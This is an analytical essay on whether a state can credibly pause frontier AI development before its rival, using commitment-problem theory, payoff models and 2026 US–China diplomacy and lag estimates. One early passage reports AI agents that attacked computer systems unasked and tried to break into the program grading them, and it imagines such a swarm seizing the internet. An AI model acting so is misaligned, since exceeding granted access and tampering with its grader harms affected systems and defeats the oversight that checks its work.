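# Credible commitment when one state pauses frontier AI development first

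## What it means for one state to pause first

A state pauses frontier AI development when it halts, by law or by order, all work on its territory that would make the most capable AI systems more capable. Existing systems stay in use, and research into making them safe continues. A slowdown, or pacing, limits how fast capabilities may improve but doesn't stop the improvement. A state that pauses or slows down before its rival does is the first mover. The rival, called the second state, can then join the pause or slowdown, or use the time to advance its own AI systems.

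Most discussion casts the United States as the first mover and China as the second state, because the United States leads. The logic does not require that order, and the risks look rather different when another state pauses first.

### What a pause would stop

To build a frontier model, developers fill data centres with many thousands of specialised chips and run them together for weeks or months. The field calls this computing power compute, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes it as "the most important ingredient" of frontier AI. In a training run, the chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text well, then adjust them further as the model attempts tasks such as writing software and a grader scores the results. Developers also do research, running smaller experiments to learn which methods, data or designs will get more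 out of the same chips.

People used to do nearly all of that research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names this as the main cause of the much faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026. He uses the usual term, recursive self-improvement, for the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.

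A pause as defined above would have to cover training runs, the experiments that lead up to them, and the AI systems that design and run those experiments. The last of these is new and hard to monitor, because a government can find a large data centre more easily than it can tell whether the AI agents running inside are repairing a bank's software or working on the next model.

Much AI activity would continue during a pause. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and customers could get more out of those models by letting them run longer on each problem. Chip production and data center construction would also continue unless the pause covered them, so a state that paused for a year might end the year with more compute than it had at the start. Safety research would continue too, though it is hard to separate from product development, since a method that makes a model follow instructions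 more reliably also makes it a better product. Development in other countries would not be covered by the pause.

### Alone, in turns or together

A pause is unilateral when one state stops and the other has not committed to doing the same. It is simultaneous when both stop on the same date. It is staggered when both intend to stop, but at different times or in alternating steps.

These categories would be harder to tell apart in practice. A state that pauses in the hope that its rival will follow cannot know at the time whether its pause will be staggered or unilateral, since that depends on what the rival does later. Even a simultaneous pause has a small first-mover problem, because each side has to stop before it can confirm that the other has.

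A pause by one company is different from a pause by a state. In September 2026 several AI executives called for slower development, and David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied that the easiest course was for them to agree not to build superintelligence (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Sacks has a point, because the executives do set the pace. But a company that stops alone loses its customers, and probably some of its engineers, to domestic competitors, and barely slows its country's frontier development. An agreement among all the American companies would slow it, but Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

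Unlike a company, a state can bind every developer on its territory. It can also bargain with a foreign government, loosen or tighten export controls, and penalize broken promises. Beijing would have little reason to respond if Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google carried on, but it would have more reason to respond if the United States paused all three.

### The situation in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has paused, and the most prominent plan for slowing down rejects a pause outright. In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for acting. One was recursive self-improvement, and the other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over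 the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The plan that followed has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
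3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host outside evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve AI, so that the process is never fully automated, and would govern the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a pause more bluntly in this November essay than in the first, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe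 that safe development is possible. Amodei also argues that Washington should seek coordination with Beijing on safety while maintaining export controls.

The order of the steps matters here, and Amodei says they need not come strictly in sequence. If the democracies limit their own pace at step two while step three is still under negotiation, they would be the first to slow down, if not to pause. Amodei maintains that coordinated pacing can gain time without sacrificing the American lead. That presumably depends a good deal on export controls to slow China while the United States limits its own pace.

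The Trump administration does not accept even this much. On September 13, the day after Amodei's call, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang). He said some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but did not want to lose the edge over China. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies regard the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving.

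The administration claims that China will catch up if America slows down, and that America is safer if it gets there first. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second, because winning offers little protection if nobody can control the system that the winner builds. The first claim also assumes that China keeps going, so it is an argument against pausing alone and has little force against a pause that China joins. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over the dangers of AI, assumed the opposite that same weekend, hoping that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusions as their American counterparts. Coxon thought mutual slowing "should be easy" in that case. In the remarks that Superville and Tang report, neither side gave evidence about what China would do.

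The two governments have begun to talk. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). During the September visit, they agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' texts, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". A Chinese commerce ministry official said in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) that the first exchange had taken place during that month's trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng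 and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the dialogue and agreed to hold the next round by the end of November.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported finding no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

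Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump lists super intelligence among the areas for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The readout records no agreement on military decisions, which is a reason for some caution about what the Chinese side thinks it has promised. Neither account mentions a limit on training, a date for one, a right to inspect anything or a further session of the AI dialogue.

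The United States and China kept competing over AI around the time of the summit. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding was unrelated to that competition. By December 2026 the two countries had agreed on a channel for warnings and, according to Bessent, reached an understanding about weapons, but these talks had produced no commitment on how fast or how far either country would develop AI.

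### Who might go first

If the leading state pauses first, it stays ahead of its rival for a while and can watch what the rival does. How long it stays ahead is disputed, and matters a great deal. The danger to the leader therefore comes late, but it may be severe. Restarting its laboratories will not help if the rival has already overtaken it and gained a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on the others.

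A follower that pauses has no lead to fall back on. Every month in which the leader carries on widens the existing gap, so if China stopped first it would be relying on American restraint from the first day. American officials might not give China credit for pausing, either. Bessent thinks that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", and an official who shares that view might assume that China had paused because it was short of chips. Still, a follower's pause would remove the reason that Trump and Johnson gave for not slowing down, which a leader's pause cannot do.

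A middle power such as Britain, France or Japan is not about to win the AI race, so it would not give up a victory by pausing, but it would risk losing business, talent and a say in how others use the technology. The two leading states could also ignore its pause, unless it controls something they need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Dutch decision to stop selling those machines would matter far more to Washington and Beijing than a Dutch decision to stop training models.

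### Promises, assurances and guarantees

In each of these cases the first mover acts now and hopes for something later. Suppose a woman buys a second-hand bicycle from a stranger in another city, and he promises to post it tomorrow if she pays today. His promise is credible if he will still have good reason to send the bicycle once he has the money, perhaps because he sells bicycles every week and depends on good reviews.

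An assurance is anything that makes paying first less dangerous. The seller's promise may be one, if it is credible. Other examples are a video call in which he shows the buyer the bicycle, an agreement to pay half now and half on delivery, and a service that holds the money until the parcel arrives. Some of these work even if the seller is dishonest. A guarantee is a narrower kind of assurance. It is a promise about what someone will do if things go wrong, such as the sales website's promise to refund the buyer. Between states, a security guarantee is a promise to defend or aid a state if it is harmed (a positive guarantee) or a promise not to harm it (a negative one). Like the seller's promise, a guarantee may be broken, though by a different party.

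A state that pauses first differs from the buyer in two ways. First, states have no equivalent of the sales website to oversee them, and no court can force a great power to pay compensation. Second, the buyer's loss can be measured in money, so a refund restores her to where she was, whereas a state that has lost a race for decisive advantage may have nobody left who could compensate it.

How much assurance a state needs before pausing first depends on how badly it would fare if its rival exploited the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values a pause that both sides keep at 80, a continued race at 50, and a pause that its rival exploits at 30. If it thinks its rival will follow with probability *p*, pausing first is worth 80*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which equals 50 when *p* is 0.4. The state therefore needs to think there is at least a 40 per cent chance that its rival will follow,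 and it may never believe that of a rival it distrusts. If inspections, a long lead or some other arrangement raised the value of the exploited pause from 30 to 50, the required probability would fall to zero, and the state could pause first without trusting its rival at all.

The figure for the race matters just as much, and people who disagree about pausing often disagree about this figure. Someone who expects a race to end with AI systems that nobody controls will put it well below 50. That makes pausing alone look better by comparison, though perhaps by less than one might hope. A rival racing alone could also build an uncontrollable system, so the figure for the exploited pause would have to fall too.

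Raising the probability that the second state follows is valuable, but the first mover still depends on another government's choice. The harder test is to assume that the second state does not follow and ask what would have to be true for the first mover to be no worse off.

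## Why a promise to follow may not be kept

A government can promise in good faith to follow a rival's pause and then break the promise a year later, because by then the pause has changed what the government stands to gain. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which an agreement that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. They developed the idea to explain wars, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave it the form that most later work builds on.

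### How a rising state loses the power to promise

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so for any war there is some peaceful division that would have left both better off. Fearon asked why governments that understand this still fight. One of his answers concerns cases where one state is gaining strength on another.

1. War is costly, so there are peaceful deals that both states prefer to it.
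2. No court or police force stands above states, so each keeps a deal only while keeping it is worthwhile.
3. One state will soon be stronger than it is now.
4. Once it is stronger it can demand a larger share, because its rival would do worse in a war than before. An earlier promise doesn't alter that.
5. The most it can credibly offer today is whatever it can hand over at once, plus the share that its weakened rival could still hold on to later.
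6. If the declining state can get more than that by fighting now, it fights.

The size of the shift decides the matter. Take the simple case in which the rising state makes the demands, and the declining state either accepts them or fights. Write *p*₁ for the declining state's chance of winning a war this year and *p*₂ for its chance from next year on. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year relative to this one, and let *c* be the cost of war, expressed as a share of each year's prize. Fearon's condition, rewritten from the declining state's side, is that it fights when

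*p*₁ − δ*p*₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + *c*).

Suppose δ is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1. A prize worth 1 every year is then worth 10 in total, and a war costs 1. If the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning, fighting now is worth 7 − 1 = 6. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can at best give it all of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year, the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.5, and the rising state will give it only just enough to prevent a war. That is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, which is worth 3.6 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 4.6, so the declining state fights. (In the formula, 0.25 is greater than 0.11.) If its chance had fallen only to 0.68, peace could have been worth 6.22, and it would not have fought.

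A permanent split of 65 to 35 would be worth 6.5 to the declining state and 3.5 to the rising one. Both would sign it, because each would get more than it can expect from the war. But from next year the rising state could take 60 instead of 35, and the declining state knows that it would.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might in principle have calmed them by promising restraint in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary had much to lose. Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, since a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage anyway. He claims only that this fear made Germany's leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

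In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) states more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, the total amount the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a tenth of everything at stake, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough.

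That is a big shift, and Powell concedes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that the requirement may look suspect. A state that sees its position slipping can usually make up some of the loss by spending more on arms, but a state that has paused its AI development has given up that remedy.

### Hidden information is a different problem

Governments also fail to reach agreements because each knows things that the other doesn't and has reason to lie about them. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese could not easily correct the Russians, because a bare announcement that their army was better than it looked would have convinced nobody, and explaining how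 they planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Fearon also shows, in a simple bargaining model, that if a state gives up and risks nothing by announcing how willing it is to fight, the announcement doesn't change what the other state demands.

In the commitment problem, each state understands the other's motives perfectly and knows that the other would like to avoid the costs of fighting. More information may even make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew steadily more certain that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

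Secret cheating and a later change of mind call for different remedies. If Washington can't tell whether Beijing is running a secret training programme, inspectors can help. But Washington may instead know that Beijing sincerely means to stop and will want to start again once the lead is within reach. In that case, learning more about Chinese intentions only confirms the fear, and inspectors are useful only if somebody will act on what they find.

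Real wars usually involve both a commitment problem and private information, so Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the two in the laboratory. The commitment problem made conflict much more common, while private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. In a later experiment on preventive war, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that such wars almost disappeared when fighting was very costly and the rising side made a large enough offer at the start. People in a laboratory risk some money, not their country, so I take these results as support for the logic rather than a forecast of what a government would do.

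### Pausing as a decline by choice

A state that pauses first chooses to become the declining state. After a year in which only its rival advances, it will have a lower chance of ending up ahead in AI than it has today. Continuing to race is the equivalent of fighting here, because a race is expensive and dangerous for both sides and both may prefer a deal that avoids it. The second state might propose that the first stop now, and promise to stop too once it has caught up. But after catching up, it would have a better chance in a renewed race than it had before, and so less reason to keep its promise.

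The analogy is loose in places, so the inequality should not be read as a formula for AI. In Fearon's model, a war settles the division of the prize for good, while an AI race continues. Decline is also permanent in the model, but a paused state can restart its laboratories, at least for a while.

The threat to restart holds the second state to its promise, but that threat may be weaker than it looks. Fearon notes that the declining state also has a commitment problem, because its bargaining position would not weaken if it could bind itself to fight later. A government that paused because it dreads a race will be slow to start one again, and its rival will know this. If *c* rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in the example above, the value of fighting now falls from 6 to 3. The value of peace also falls, from 4.6 to 1.9, because the rising state can now leave its rival only 0.1 a year without provoking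 it. The declining state still does better by fighting, so greater fear of the race does not by itself make it safe to stop first.

The prospect of future dealings, which gives people a reason to keep many ordinary promises, may not help much either. If a supplier cheats a shop this month, the shop can go elsewhere next month. But Fearon compares states in the worst case to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim would be dead and unable to retaliate, so the prospect of meeting again would not deter the shooter. A race for decisive advantage could be like this. Giving the future more weight can even do harm. In Tingley's laboratory experiments, it led to more costly breakdowns when players' bargaining strength was changing. A player who expects to bargain from weakness for a long time has more reason to refuse a deal now.

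Pausing also resembles ceding strategic territory, which immediately makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. A war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Powell describes a later, more encouraging result of Fearon's. If every small concession shifts power only slightly, the two states never fight, and one gives way to the other bit by bit. If some concession produces a sudden large jump in power, they may fight. No one can settle by theory whether AI progress contains such a jump, for example at the point where AI systems can do all AI research.

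Racing is also risky. The state that is behind in a race is the declining one, so it has a declining state's reasons to use force while it can. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to this case and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

### Bargaining over power itself

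Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state that frightens its rival doesn't just give up some of the strength it is about to gain. In the usual models, states bargain over a prize but not over the changes in their relative power. Chadefaux lets them bargain over military resources as well, so every offer divides both. In this model war never happens, however large or rapid the shift in power would have been, because the rising state hands over enough resources now that it can't exploit its rival later.

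States have accepted limits on their own arming before. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1951, France and Germany agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that neither could arm against the other in secret. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases have left no trace, because states often hold back from arming when they can guess how a rival would respond.

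When the first state pauses, the second could simultaneously give up some of its capacity to exploit the pause. It might shut down its largest training sites or put some of its chips under joint guard. This would be more credible than a promise because a state can't undo it overnight.

Chadefaux also lists ways such bargains fail, and they look rather serious for AI. A state cannot hand over knowledge or experience. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided into small pieces. And when the same thing brings both wealth and power, a state may be unwilling to give it up; Chadefaux doubts, for instance, that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. He thinks the problem with knowledge matters less than it seems, since knowledge wins wars only when combined with material resources. In AI the material resource is chips, so a limit on chips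 would solve much of that problem, unless better methods let developers get far more out of the chips they keep. The overlap of wealth and power is harder to solve, because a data centre that can train the next model can also serve a country's banks and hospitals.

### What the second state wants

The argument so far has assumed that the second state would rather win than stop, but it may prefer to stop. Suppose it sees that its rival has paused. It can exploit the pause by continuing to race, or it can pause too. Game theorists write the value of exploiting the pause as *T* and the value to each state of a joint pause as *R*. If both race, each gets *P*. A state that pauses while the other races gets *S*.

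In a prisoner's dilemma, each state most prefers to race while the other pauses, then a joint pause, then a joint race, and least prefers to pause alone (*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*). Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so a second state that sees its rival stop will keep racing. In a stag hunt, each state prefers a joint pause to racing while the other pauses (*R* > *T*). The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so a hunter who trusts the others will stay with them. A second state with these preferences will join the pause, because its rival has already stopped and it no longer risks pausing alone.

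A state can therefore safely pause first if it knows it is in a stag hunt. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble with a stag hunt, since they could talk. But a state that meant to exploit the pause would offer the same reassurances as one that meant to join it, so the first mover could not tell from talk alone which it faced.

The previous section worked out, for one set of figures, how confident the first mover must be. In general, if *q* is its estimate of the chance that the rival will follow, pausing first pays when

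*q* ≥ (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*).

If the first mover's payoff is 4 when both states pause (*R*), 2 when neither does (*P*) and 0 when it pauses but its rival cheats (*S*), pausing first is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival keeps its promise is at least 0.5. If some arrangement raises *S* to 1.5, so that the first mover loses much less when its rival cheats, a chance of 0.2 is enough.

An assurance can therefore help by raising *q* or by raising *S*. Raising *S* requires nothing of the second state. One way to raise *q* is to provide information showing that the second state prefers a joint pause, though honest information might show the opposite. The other is to change the second state's payoffs. Suppose it values exploiting the pause at 5, joining it at 4 and a renewed race at 2. If inspectors would catch it cheating with probability *d*, and the first mover would then restart in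 time to bring back the race, the expected value of cheating is 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*. This is less than the value of joining when *d* is above one third.

### How much fear a pause needs

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of this kind to model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1. The other state scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the state that gets there first loses control, both states score −*C*.

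Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has none. They justify the 15 per cent figure with surveys of AI researchers. But pausing slows a state down. When two equally capable states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one of them pauses while the other races, and both are fairly sure of what superintelligence requires, the pausing state's chance drops to about 18 per cent.

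Write *s* for the racer's chance of keeping control (0.85), σ for the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ, and *L* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. A state prefers to join a rival's pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and prefers to pause even while its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

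With equal states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A state will join a pause if it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, but it will stop alone only if it thinks losing control would be nearly nine times as bad. The table shows the payoffs from the equations for four values of *C*, and how likely the rival must be to follow for pausing first to be worthwhile.

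| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Chance *q* needed to pause first | 49% | 33% | 11% | 0 |

At *C* = 1 the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 2 and *C* = 5 they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. At *C* = 10 each state stops regardless of what the other does.

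A large lead can also produce a situation called Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard prefers to race. The leader accepts this because it would still have a 62 per cent chance of winning. Equal states also become more willing to pause alone if σ doubles, which lowers the threshold from 8.9 to about 2.2, or if *W* is cut to 0.7, which lowers it to about 5.9.

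These figures depend on some generous assumptions. In the model, a state that pauses develops AI very carefully rather than stopping, so even when both states pause, one still reaches superintelligence, and at no risk. The states choose only once, so neither can detect cheating and restart, and the model cannot represent one state pausing before the other. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic version would unfold over time.

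They also give both states the same *C*, an assumption that matters most for a first mover. The *q* it needs depends on its own fear, but the actual *q* depends on its rival's. If Washington's *C* is 5 and Beijing's is 1, Washington needs only an 11 per cent chance that Beijing will follow, but Beijing does better by racing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' *C* is rising, and cite open letters from 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. I find this evidence weak. A government gives up little by signing a declaration, the polls are mostly American, and none of it shows how China's leaders weigh losing control of AI against losing the race.

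### Would Beijing follow?

Chinese officials and advisers have so far rejected calls to slow down. On September 14 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). On December 2 Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", as Faisal reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

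Some of the hostility was to the particular offer. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported Chinese experts' view that Americans on both sides of the argument want to contain China. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International, 2026, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*). The same article reported that Beijing had updated its own framework for AI risks, so rejecting the plan did not mean dismissing the dangers.

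McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), expects China to refuse meaningful limits on its AI, or to accept them and cheat, so long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the two countries' 2024 talks on AI, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. In McGuire's view, China would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts, and it has a poor record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make. Chinese military strategists have argued that the Soviet Union's concessions in arms control negotiations contributed to its decline.

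This is a strong case against expecting China to accept a freeze while it is behind. It applies less to a pause that the United States begins alone, which would let China close the gap. Such a pause would remove Beijing's main objection to an agreement, but it would also offer Beijing what McGuire says it wants, and Beijing would be most tempted to continue development just as it caught up.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI strategy, is more hopeful. He met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in China before the May summit. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), he reports that they complained about export controls and then asked to shift the conversation from competition to "managed risk". He believes that a shared threat can support cooperation without any trust. But one of the people he met said that nuclear coordination with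 the United States "did not end well for the Soviet Union", the same lesson McGuire's strategists drew from history. Beall also wants the two countries to cooperate only on a narrow set of dangers, while America competes as hard as it can on everything else.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it into doing so. If they are right, Beijing may value exploiting a pause less than American officials assume. It could still want to match what the United States has built, and a state can take the lead without setting out to win a race. Keeping a promise also depends on Beijing's ability to enforce a pause at home. Charlie Andrade, in the China Focus student prize essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026),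 counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in the two countries, all closely tied to their governments, which would make enforcement easier for Beijing but would not give it a reason to enforce a pause.

These statements are evidence about proposals from American companies, or about agreements in general. Washington has never offered to stop first, so nobody has had to say how China would respond. The public refusals are not binding, and they don't point to bad faith, because a government that planned to exploit an American pause would be better off welcoming the idea. But they also give a first mover no reason for optimism. With *S* at 0, the first mover in the earlier example needs even odds that the rival will follow, and even the hopeful observers have not produced evidence for odds that good.

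## How long a paused leader stays ahead

If the first state to pause is ahead when it stops, it can restart at any time before its rival catches up and still be in front, even if the rival never meant to join the pause. This assurance doesn't depend on anyone's promise. In the terms of the last section, a long lead raises *S*, the value of pausing while the other side races. But estimates of the lead often measure different things, and the most frequently quoted number is the wrong one for this purpose.

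### Lag, catch-up time and response window

The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If the best Chinese model in December matches the best American model from June, the lag is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader paused. It can be longer or shorter than the lag, because the follower may progress more slowly or more quickly than the leader did. The response window is the catch-up time left once the leader has noticed the follower's advance and restarted development. If catch-up takes twelve months, noticing takes three and restarting takes two, the window is seven months. If the follower races openly, the leader loses no time to detection and the window is ten months.

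Most published estimates measure the calendar lag. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks, including two that its developer could not have trained on. Dan Wang gives a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

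Some recent figures are lower. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, did about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) from any country have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. But when the UK institute and CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, they found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

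China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. These percentages measure differences in test scores, not time. Near the top of a benchmark, a few points can take many months to gain.

Estimates of the lag in months depend on the method used. Capability rises in jumps with each release, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model below or above it makes the lag look too long or too short, and that it is better to fit a smooth line to each country's releases. All these methods leave out unreleased models. The evidence seems to support a lag of four to eight months.

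tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that what matters for pacing is the gap there would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and copying from American models. If the United States stops, some of the second part dries up.

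### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

Gan (2026) models this idea in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Each month, the follower's own research adds a certain amount of capability, and diffusion of knowledge from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. While the leader keeps advancing, the follower always has something new to learn from it. Once the leader pauses, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to copy each month, so it has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

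Write *k* for the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* for the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. If own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*k*.

Suppose the follower has kept pace six months behind the leader, with a gap of 100 points, so it gains 16.7 points a month. If four fifths of that gain comes from diffusion, *u* is 4 and *k* is 0.133. After the leader halts, the follower gains 69 points in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six, so catching up takes twelve months, twice the original lag. If all its progress had come from its own research, it would have kept gaining 16.7 points a month and caught up in six months.

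Gan's full version also allows progress to accelerate. Compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and better models make research more productive. In this version, a follower that is six months behind and twelve months from catching up must get 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an input to the model, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress relies on American models and algorithms. Gan chose the rate of diffusion that reproduces that estimate. The model therefore shows how a six-month lag could become a twelve-month catch-up time and what that would require, but not that it would happen. Nobody has measured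 the 81 per cent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are less optimistic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long international halt. They think that with an American pause alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That is about as long as the current lag, so the estimate would be right if Chinese developers could keep up their present speed with nothing new to copy. The six-month and twelve-month estimates therefore differ mostly because they assume different things about how much of China's progress depends on copying.

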